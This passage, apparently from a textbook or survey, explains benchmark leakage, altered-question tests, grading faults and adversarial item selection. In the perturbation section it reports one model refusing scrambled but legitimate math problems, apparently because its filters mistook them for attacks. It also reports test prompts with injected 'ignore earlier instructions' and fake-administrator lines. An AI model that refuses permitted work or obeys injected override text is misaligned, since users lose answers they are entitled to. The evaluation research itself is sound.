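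How much this matters depends on whether the developer can list the conditions in advance. A factory with fixed cameras and lighting can collect examples of nearly everything its system will face, train on some and test on the rest. The maker of a self-driving car can't do this for every kind of weather, damage and roadside object. One option is to leave a known condition out of training to estimate how well the training method carries over to a new one. For example, a team with pictures of fog, rain and snow could train a model on the fog and rain, test it on the snow, and then train the final system on all three.

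## Leaked questions and altered questions

If a language model was trained on much of the web, its training data probably includes questions from public benchmarks, often with the answers. Text benchmarks can leak more completely than ImageNet did, because a single file may hold every question and answer.

### How questions leak

People post benchmark files online, print sample questions in papers and discuss the answers in forums, and any of this text can end up in training data. Coding questions often come from public code repositories, which also contain the solutions. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model, and this text may include close variants of test questions from that model's own training data. An agent that can search the web during a test may find the question online even if it wasn't in the training data.

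Searching the training data for copies of test questions catches only some of the leaked questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that standard methods miss *semantic duplicates*, which are training items with the same content as a test question but different wording.

Leaked questions can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a model answers 80% of new questions correctly, but only 70% when they contain typos. If it remembers the answers to half of a test and still recognises those questions with typos, it scores 90% on the clean test and 85% on the one with typos, so the measured drop is 5 points instead of 10.

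Leakage can also make a model look more fragile than it is. Suppose a test changes the numbers in leaked questions, and the model solves the changed versions as well as any new questions. It scores 80% on the changed versions but 90% on the originals, because it has already seen the originals in training.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch (a change to the code). Hidden tests check that the patch works and that the rest of the software still runs. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen from 1,699 after three experts checked each one for faulty tests and unclear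 descriptions.

Companies quoted SWE-bench Verified scores in most major model launches until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tasks they still failed had faulty tests. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

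To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 could see the task, the original human fix and the hidden tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the changed line of code from a task's ID alone.

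This is strong evidence that the models had seen those tasks, since nobody could guess the exact wording of a comment. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but gives no figure for how much their scores rose or for the share of tasks with strong signs of leakage.

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. One task requires a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another task's description covers only one of the three problems that the original patch solved, but the tests check all three. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the share of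 faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

Leakage and faulty tests make each other worse. When tests require a name that the task description doesn't give, a model will usually fail unless it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included the fact that a parameter called `edit_only` had been introduced around version 4.1 of Django, a web framework. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the description didn't specify it.

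OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks on which it had found fewer signs of leakage. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that this advice lasted five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers had found 249.

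By then, the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 points of that score came from broken tasks. If 249 are broken, at least 14.4 points did. Models may have passed some of the broken tasks from memory, and they probably passed others because the tests were lax enough to accept incomplete fixes.

Ganhotra notes that companies have kept publishing scores on these benchmarks while acknowledging the problem in footnotes. OpenAI mentioned "evidence of memorization" on SWE-Bench Pro when it launched GPT-5.5, and Anthropic made a similar disclosure about several versions of SWE-bench when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

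### Changing a question while keeping its answer known

Getting a model to recite a solution can prove leakage, but a failure to recite doesn't rule it out. Another check is to alter the question and see whether the model can still answer it:

1. Choose questions with known answers and mark the parts that can change, such as names and numbers.
2. Write new versions and calculate the correct answer to each.
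3. Check that each version has one correct answer and is about as hard as the original.
4. Give the model both versions with the same instructions, and grade both in the same way.
5. Compare the results pair by pair.

If the model gets *b* pairs right only in the original version and *c* pairs right only in the altered version, its accuracy across *n* pairs drops by

$$\frac{b-c}{n}$$

If a model answers 100 questions and an altered version of each, and gets 12 right only in the original form and 4 right only in the altered form, its score drops by 8 points. Comparing each pair also shows that 16 results changed, while the two total scores would show only the drop.

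The table applies several kinds of change to an invented question.

| Change | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Maya has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left? | 7 |
| Name | Omar has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left? | 7 |
| Wording | After giving away 5 of her 12 apples, how many does Maya have? | 7 |
| Irrelevant detail | Maya has 12 apples, 3 of them small, and gives away 5. How many are left? | 7 |
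| Number | Maya has 15 apples and gives away 5. How many are left? | 10 |
| Structure | Maya has 12 apples and gets 5 more. How many does she have? | 17 |
| Missing fact | Maya has 12 apples and gives some away. How many are left? | Can't be determined |

A model that has memorised "7" as the answer to a leaked question passes every test that alters the question without changing the answer, so it looks perfectly robust. It fails when an alteration changes the correct answer. Rewording is therefore a poor way to detect memorised answers, although it is a reasonable way to test whether wording affects a model that hasn't seen the question.

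### GSM-Symbolic and newer tests

Two benchmarks from 2024 applied this kind of check to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. GSM1k used newly written questions of the same type. GSM-Symbolic turned 100 of the original questions into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times, making 5,000 variants. The GSM-Symbolic paper tested 25 models, found lower scores on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning abilities.

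Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of those models. The test compares a model's score on 5,000 variants, made from only 100 templates, with its score on only 100 questions. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. After allowing for differences in difficulty between templates, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20 models.

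Contrary to the first study's claim, the variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The small model phi-2 stopped losing accuracy on the variants when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so its errors probably came from calculation. For two other models, the only explanation they found was patterns learned from training data.

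This undermines the original study's sweeping conclusion, but a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because a difference of a few points is easy to miss with only 100 templates. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. It applies 13 changes to the text, such as reversing the word order, mixing two problems together or writing the text in a zigzag. The mathematics and the answers stay the same, and the prompt explains how to recover the original for all but the simplest change.

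GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while the open-weight models lost up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. A user would still get no answer, but a refusal is weak evidence of how well the model does mathematics.

Some of the open-weight models' failures may also come from trouble reading the altered text rather than from weak mathematics. Two of these models scored 0% when the changes broke words into single characters, which suggests that they couldn't recover the question. The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are good evidence that these models can unscramble text, but weaker evidence that they solved the problems afresh, because both contests were public and a model that recognised a problem could still recall its answer.

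*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) combined changes that should preserve the answer with ones that should make the model decline to give one. The study turned the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests and ran them on four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models handled rewording, typos and new layouts well. All four did badly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

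All four also fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. That result is harder to interpret because some of the added sentences told the model to ignore earlier instructions or claimed to come from an administrator, yet Golsefid counted only the original answer as correct. A model that follows a later instruction may be doing what the user appears to want.

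### Altered pictures

The clearest evidence that altered questions can expose leakage comes from models that researchers contaminated on purpose. *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies vision-language models and alters the picture instead of the words. In one example, the question is about the speed limit on a road, and the sign shows 35 in the original picture and 45 in the altered one.

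To make an altered picture, they picked one of the wrong options at random as the new answer. GPT-4o then described a scene in which that option would be correct, and an image generator drew the scene while following the outlines of the original. People discarded every result without one clear answer. This left 440 of 765 pictures from RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and 495 of 1,500 from MMStar, which collects questions from older benchmarks.

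Park and colleagues then trained copies of two open models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on the test questions and answers for one to three passes. They trained some copies with standard fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own weights, and others with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The table shows accuracy on the MMStar questions.

| Model | Passes over the test | Original pictures | Altered pictures | Change in points |
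|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, clean | 0 | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 1 | 52.5% | 44.2% | −8.3 |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 3 | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, clean | 0 | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, LoRA | 1 | 78.4% | 71.3% | −7.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, LoRA | 3 | 96.0% | 63.6% | −32.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, standard | 3 | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |

Both clean models scored higher on the altered pictures, while every contaminated copy scored lower. The clean models' gains show that the altered questions were easier, perhaps because the generator often drew the important object larger and more clearly. The contaminated copies' loss of accuracy therefore can't be explained by harder questions.

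The same gains are a problem for the rule that Park and colleagues propose, which flags a model if its score falls at all. Because the altered pictures are so much easier than the originals, a slightly contaminated model could gain 10 points without being flagged. If the altered pictures were slightly harder, the rule would flag clean models. On pairs of real photographs, where nobody had made the second picture easier, the clean LLaVA model gained only 0.3 points.

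Weaker leaks were also harder to detect. After one training pass over paraphrased questions, one LLaVA copy's score on MMStar fell only from 47.3% to 46.1%. When the researchers mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 ordinary training examples, the model's score fell by 1.8 points, or 8 of 440 pictures. That leak hadn't raised the model's score on the original pictures, so there may have been little memorisation to detect.

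The researchers also rotated the order of the multiple-choice options, which keeps the answer the same, and gave credit only if the model was right in every order. The clean Qwen2-VL model lost 6.1 points. The copy that had reached 99.0% after three passes of standard fine-tuning lost 6.3 points, so this test made it look as steady as the clean model. The corresponding LoRA copy lost 40 points. Rotating the options can therefore reveal contamination, but it can also miss a severe case.

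### When the altered question is harder or broken

Without a clean model for comparison, a drop in accuracy has several possible explanations. The altered question may be harder, as with GSM-Symbolic's larger numbers, or ambiguous. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of having a model solve altered math questions and found some questions on which all three failed in the same way. It suggests giving these questions to people, who might fail them too.

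In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) checked their altered questions more thoroughly than most. Their benchmark contains pairs of computing problems that look alike but need different methods. For example, a computer can quickly colour the points of a network with two colours so that no connected points match, or show that it's impossible, but no known method for three colours stays fast on large networks.

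A language model rewrote each textbook problem as a practical scenario, then kept rewriting it for up to ten rounds until a panel of four coding models failed. The simplest way to make the panel fail would have been to break the problem. To prevent this, each rewrite had to pass a validity gate:

- A program that solves the original problem must produce the stated output for every example in the rewrite.
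- Any constraint that the rewrite adds must hold for all the original test inputs.
- A model outside the panel must be able to solve the rewrite.
- The input format and numerical limits must stay the same, and the text must not name the algorithm or the class of problem.
- A model from a different company must give the text at least a minimum score for each of clarity, completeness, faithfulness and naturalness.

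Each rewrite had to pass all of these checks. Three students then compared 480 rewrites with the originals, and the researchers removed the 20 (4.2%) that a majority of the students judged unfaithful. If the rewrites the students didn't check have the same error rate, about 70 of the benchmark's 2,114 rewrites are still unfaithful.

For problems with fast solutions, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 86.0% on the originals to 56.4% on the final rewrites. For the other problems, it fell from 61.4% to 41.9%. An error rate of 4% could explain at most about 4 points of each drop, although the rate may be higher for the final rewrites, which had gone through the most changes.

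Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that models often recognise familiar problems instead of reasoning about their structure. That may be right, but the gate can't confirm it, because it doesn't check that a rewrite is as hard as the original, only that it is valid. Some rewrites stated numerical limits indirectly or put the goal after the constraints, which could make a problem harder even for someone who had never seen the textbook version. The process also searched for rewrites that made models fail, which favoured hard ones. Syntax or indentation errors caused 46.5% of the crashes in the models' programs, often because the code was cut short or had ordinary prose mixed in.

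### Faults in the testing program

Even a valid question can give a false result if the program that runs the test is faulty. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the faults they found in their own code while testing two open models on five safety benchmarks. They sorted the faults into five types.

| Fault | What happened | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The change doesn't reach the model | The program relabelled the answer options, but the prompt kept the old labels | The model looks perfectly steady |
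| The program can't read the answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the rest wrong | A change in style looks like a change in accuracy |
| The scoring breaks the benchmark's rules | On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, it counted the more stereotyped sentence as correct | A score of 99% looks like fairness but means the opposite |
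| The error estimate ignores the pairs | It resampled original and altered questions separately | The margin of error is unreliable |
| The measure doesn't suit the benchmark | It rewarded models for changing their answers, even where a fair model shouldn't | A fair model looks insensitive |

The last fault concerns whether the answer should change when the content of a question does. Reversing a claim in TruthfulQA should reverse the answer, but replacing one demographic group with another in the bias benchmark BBQ should make no difference. One model's BBQ answers didn't change at all, but this may not be a sign of fairness, because the model got only 34% right with three options and may have been guessing.

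The researchers introduced one of the faults themselves while fixing another. To classify a sentence as toxic or not, their new scorer compared the probabilities of two next words, but it checked only the 50 most likely words. Often neither word was among them, so the scorer gave a default answer. As a result, the measured effect of rewording was exactly zero. The researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

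Li and colleagues propose six checks, including whether the change appears in the prompt the model receives and whether the original score is better than guessing. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, and none could have, because two of the checks were still only proposals. A case study of one team's code can't show how common these faults are, but someone who saw only the final scores would miss most of them.

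### Sensitivity to prompt wording

Faulty grading may explain part of the well-known finding that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's score. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. The versions differed in how they asked for an answer and labelled the options, but the questions stayed the same.

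Common automatic grading methods match the answer against a fixed format or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option. With these methods, the Gemma-2 model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average rank correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

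Automatic grading doesn't always cause this problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the program could recognise equal expressions written differently, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's. Judges make mistakes too, but this one agreed closely with people who checked a sample of the answers.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts comes largely from how answers are graded. That is convincing for average scores, but less so for individual answers. In their human check of a combined sample of 300 questions, all 12 prompts led to the same result, right or wrong, on 73% of questions. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the figure was only 52%. The models' settings gave a fixed output for each prompt, so random variation doesn't explain the differences.

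A model can therefore keep nearly the same average while getting different questions right under different prompts. This may not matter to someone comparing models on a benchmark, but it is more of a concern for anyone who needs the right answer to a particular question.

### When the model has practised on altered questions

If the altered questions are valid and the grading works, a large drop in score is a warning sign. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the model may have trained on similar alterations.

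Such training material is easy to produce. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, takes its GSM-Symbolic questions from a generator that fills a fixed set of templates with new names and numbers. A developer could use a similar generator to make thousands of practice questions, and a search for exact copies of the test questions might miss them all.

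Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on semantic duplicates of some benchmark questions. Scores also rose on other questions from the same benchmark, whose duplicates the models hadn't seen, but not on related benchmarks. Training on questions that were only similar didn't have this effect. At realistic rates of leakage, training on reworded questions could raise scores on the unseen questions about as much as training on exact copies did, or more.

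This is close to domain contamination. The invented scores below show why comparing original and altered questions can miss it.

| What the model has learned | Original questions | Same templates, new numbers | Newly written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers to the test | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| How to solve the templates | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| How to solve problems of this type | 95% | 95% | 95% |

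Changing the numbers reveals which model memorised answers, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two. Newly written questions can, if they are as hard as the originals and have never been published. Recht and colleagues faced the same problem of matching difficulty when they rebuilt ImageNet. Keeping the questions unpublished makes it harder for outsiders to check them for faults, and dozens of faults remained in SWE-bench Verified even after three expert reviews of every task.

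## Questions selected because a model failed them

Benchmark makers need new questions because old ones leak and because the best models eventually get nearly all of them right. If one model fails on 1% of questions and another on 2%, a random sample of 500 will contain about five failures by the first and ten by the second, which is too few to tell them apart reliably. *Adversarial selection* addresses this by building a test from questions that a chosen model got wrong. The test gives every system the same questions, unlike an attack computed separately for each system. Those questions reflect the weaknesses of the model used to select them.

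### Two ways to collect failures

One procedure starts with a large pool of items and keeps only those that a model gets wrong. ImageNet-A is an early and widely used example. To make it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, took these steps:

1. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse with one another, so that any mistake would be a bad one, and downloaded pictures of them from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr.
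2. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each picture. They deleted the picture if any crop got the right label, or if either classifier gave the right class more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 pictures for each kind of confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx, so that a few common mistakes wouldn't fill the test.
4. Graduate students picked clear pictures that showed only one of the classes.

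For dragonflies, the researchers began with 81,413 pictures. Filtering with the classifiers left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions cut these to 1,452, and the students chose 80. The finished test has 7,500 pictures. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, labels about 2% of them correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

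In the other procedure, people write questions until a model fails. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) tests *natural language inference*, in which a model decides whether one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the examples, saw immediately whether the model had answered correctly, and had an incentive to make it fail. They wrote against BERT-Large in the first of three rounds and the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the other two. Before each later round, the makers trained the model on the examples from earlier rounds.

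### The effect on the model that selects

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines both procedures. For filtering, the researchers used 18 language models and four datasets, two of natural language inference and two of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They used each model in turn as the filter, training it briefly on the task and then using it to turn every item into a list of numbers. They trained many simple classifiers on those numbers, removed the test items that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few items qualified for removal. Finally, they tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining items.

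Filtering with a stronger model generally gave a harder test. On the inference dataset MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The multiple-choice datasets showed the same trend, but scores stayed further above chance.

The models' ranking also depended on which model had filtered the questions. Some of this may be noise, because when all the scores are between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places. But noise can't explain why, when Phang and colleagues ranked a model on a test filtered by the same base model, it nearly always fell, often by several places, and never rose. The disadvantage carried over even though the filtering and tested versions had been trained separately.

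ANLI shows a similar pattern. Most models scored at chance level on its second and third rounds, but RoBERTa-Large, which the question writers had been trying to fool, scored clearly below chance. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is more limited, because only two of their models had been used to build ANLI.

Adversarial selection doesn't always change how models rank. Ren and colleagues' correlations showed that ImageNet-A and ANLI both rank models much as ordinary tests do when the models cover a wide range of ability. Comparisons are unreliable when they set the model used to select the questions, or a closely related model, against other models.

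### A later model's gain

Papers often compare a new model with the model that built the test. Suppose the selecting model apparently failed on a share *f* of the pool, and the test consists of those items. A model's accuracy on the whole pool is

$$A_{\text{pool}} = f\,A_{\text{kept}} + (1-f)\,A_{\text{removed}}$$

By construction, the model used to select the items scores 0% on those kept and 100% on those removed. The table uses *f* = 7% and two hypothetical newer models.

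| Model | Kept items (the benchmark) | Removed items | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting model | 0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| New model X | 60% | 99% | 96.3% |
| New model Y | 60% | 95% | 92.6% |

On the benchmark, both new models appear to have gained 60 points. On the full pool, X has improved by 3.3 points, while Y has become slightly worse because it now fails on items that the benchmark leaves out. The benchmark alone can't distinguish X from Y, but testing both on a random sample of the removed items would, and this is easy if the makers kept the pool.

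### Selection by several models

Using a panel of models spreads the disadvantage among them but doesn't remove it. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, left out questions that more than half of a panel of eight models had answered correctly. Suppose that four of the other seven models got a question right. The question is then removed if the eighth model also got it right, and kept otherwise. With any other split, the eighth model's answer makes no difference. A model's own answers can therefore remove questions it got right but never ones it got wrong, so counting them can't raise its score.

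Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves this for any panel and threshold, provided the same answers are used for voting and scoring. To measure the penalty, Li drew random panels from archived results and compared a member's score with what it would have been if an outside model had voted in its place. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, members lost 4.07 points on panels of eight and 0.39 on panels of 96. On MMLU they lost 6.48 points on panels of eight and 1.03 on panels of 64.

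Selecting questions this way also lowered scores for related answers that weren't used in the selection. When eight models' answers to one version of the BigCodeBench prompts were used to select questions, the same models' answers to another version still lost 1.24 points. When half the models on the selection panel came from one family, other models in that family scored an average of 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel. This difference is small, but many leading models are also separated by small gaps.

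The panel behind MMLU-Pro was concentrated in this way, since four of its eight votes came from the Llama-2 family. Li compared models' scores on all the original MMLU questions with their scores on those that MMLU-Pro kept. The order clearly reversed in 36 pairs of models, and the one that fell behind was always a descendant of Llama-2. Among 35 models unrelated to Llama-2 that scored at least 30% on the kept questions (guessing would get 25%), only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, about as many as random sets of questions would produce. The panel is therefore unlikely to mislead a buyer comparing two strong models from other families. Li can't attribute the reversals entirely to the panel, however, because people also reviewed MMLU-Pro's questions and removed some.

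### How filtering concentrates wrong answer keys

When a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. Suppose a pool has 10,000 questions, and 2% of them, or 200, have wrong keys. The model answers 95% of the other 9,800 correctly and fails 490. If it never matches a wrong key, it is also marked wrong on all 200 faulty questions. The test then contains 690 questions, 29% of which have wrong keys.

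In general, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where π is the share of wrong keys in the pool, *c* is the share of those that get through the filter, and *f* is the share of all items that get through. Here π is 2%, *c* is 1 and *f* is 6.9%.

The assumption that *c* is 1 may be too pessimistic. A model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it, or by memorising it from a leaked copy of the test. The next table shows how much this matters and how the problem grows as models improve.

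| Model's accuracy where the key is right | Wrong keys in the test if the model never matches one | Wrong keys in the test if it matches half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 5% |
| 95% | 29% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% | 51% |

Better models make fewer real mistakes, but questions with wrong answer keys stay in the pool until someone corrects the keys. Similarly, most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had trouble with were faulty.

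*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which two separate teams had relabelled. It ran different filters on the pictures and used one team's new labels to count how many of the remaining pictures were mislabelled.

| Filter | Pictures kept | Share of kept pictures with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | about 25% | 28% |
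| Four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |

A single classifier typically failed on only about half of the wrongly labelled pictures, so the last column of the previous table is closer to what happens with ImageNet. Even so, most of the pictures that all 66 classifiers failed on had wrong labels. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything present, which is what a benchmark maker hopes to find. The exact figures are uncertain because the two relabellings differ on 14% of the pictures, but the second gives an even higher share of wrong labels for the strictest filter, at 69%.

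Careful human review can undo much of this. When Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's automatic filter to ImageNet's own pictures, 24.1% of those that passed had wrong labels. In the published ImageNet-A, which the graduate students had reviewed, one annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the pictures they could judge, a rate no higher than in ImageNet as a whole. The comparison is loose, since the two pools differed and the annotator could judge only 140 of 200 pictures. But 10% fits well with Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate that people score about 90%, because even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on mislabeled pictures.

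ImageNet-Hard had worse labels. It kept pictures that a CLIP model had failed to classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops, and removed 2,280 with debatable labels. Guo still found that 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

Label errors on this scale can change a conclusion about robustness. The average effective robustness of 22 CLIP-type models on ImageNet-Hard was −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 with corrected ones. The corrected labels may have favoured these models, because AI judges supplied many of the corrections from options that a CLIP-type model had helped to generate. On the half of the test with human corrections, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4. Some of the remaining deficit may be a selection penalty, since a CLIP model was used to choose the pictures.

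Humanity's Last Exam, a test for language models, has similar problems. Its makers selected its 2,500 expert-level questions because models at the time failed them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question, with models' answers as additional evidence. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revised questions had a wrong answer, though some had only a faulty explanation. Models typically gained 7 to 10 points on the corrected exam. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed.

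Some of that gain may come from clearer questions being easier, rather than from better answer keys. Using models' answers to find errors could also have biased some of the new keys towards the answers models tend to give. Apart from breaking one tie, the corrections left the seven models that Zhai and colleagues list in the same order. So the original exam seriously understated what these models could do but still ranked them reasonably well.

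### Disputed keys in MMLU

Researchers can use the same effect to find wrong answer keys. One MMLU question asks which of four things is a biotic factor, meaning a living part of the environment, that could affect a population's growth. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the key marks "destruction of the ozone layer" as correct, when the right option is a sudden reduction in the animals' food. If strong models all reject the key on a question like this, the key is probably wrong.

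Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this idea in a preprint of 1 December 2026, which EconoTimes covers in *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these questions, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was correct on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different answer for the other.

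An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found 34 of the 63 errors, and Yue and Vance found the other 29. MMLU-Redux had also corrected 51 other keys in the comparison, so the known errors total 114, or about 2% of the questions. At least 91% of the disputed questions had errors. This is much higher than the 29% in the worked example because the rule was stricter. It required twelve models to agree on one answer, and models that make real mistakes on hard questions tend to choose different wrong options. A benchmark maker who keeps every question that all the models fail, even when their answers differ, would collect more real failures along with the wrong keys.

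Removing only the questions that all 12 models disputed would also have left most of the known errors in place. Of the 85 questions that MMLU-Redux had corrected, all 12 models rejected the key on only 34. On the other 51 (60%), at least one model matched the wrong key or chose a different option.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a grading fault on harder tests, where models are more likely to share real misconceptions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined 198 questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science test. On six questions, four models from different families agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of the six were grading faults, in which the models' answer was right but in a different format. The other four were errors that all the models made, such as giving an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram.

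*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, falls between these results. It examined 94 questions that all twelve of its models had missed and to which at least eight had given the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys without seeing the models' answers and found problems with 59. Some keys were wrong, some were outdated, and some left out a second defensible answer. The reviewer is also a language model and may share the others' mistakes, so the study released the flagged questions for doctors to check.

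Reviewing every question by hand is expensive, but choosing which ones experts see first can cut the cost. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions flagged by the method in *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) were flawed. Having AI judges do the whole review is riskier. In Guo's study, two AI judges worked fairly well on filtered ImageNet pictures, but on ImageNet-A they jointly caught only one of the wrong labels that the human annotator found.

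### What selected failures can show

Adversarial selection still finds failures that a random sample would miss. If a model fails on one in 10,000 pictures, a random test of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure, while a filter applied to a million pictures should find about 100. Researchers can then look for a common cause. After viewing tens of thousands of candidates for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, shortcuts that would raise their scores on an ordinary test.

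Many of the failures also remain after the wrong labels are removed. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, and tested 36 other models that weren't used to select them. These models averaged 22% accuracy on the full set and 44% on the 444 pictures that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. Wrong labels and pictures showing more than one class had therefore made the test look harder than it was, but the models still failed, on average, on more than half of the confirmed pictures.

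Makers can also keep a test useful as models improve by repeating the selection with a stronger model, as ANLI's makers did after the first round. They need to check the answer keys again each time, because a larger share of the questions that a stronger model fails will have wrong keys. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that selected its questions. Li recommends that makers name the models on the panel and their families, state the rule for keeping a question, and release each model's result on every question.

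A verified failure supports the claim that a system can fail in a certain way, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that it never does. But the score on a test built from such failures doesn't measure how often the system fails in use. DenseNet-121's 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't mean that it mislabels 98% of photographs. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam from easy questions that some model had got wrong, so a score on it doesn't give the failure rate on easy questions in general.

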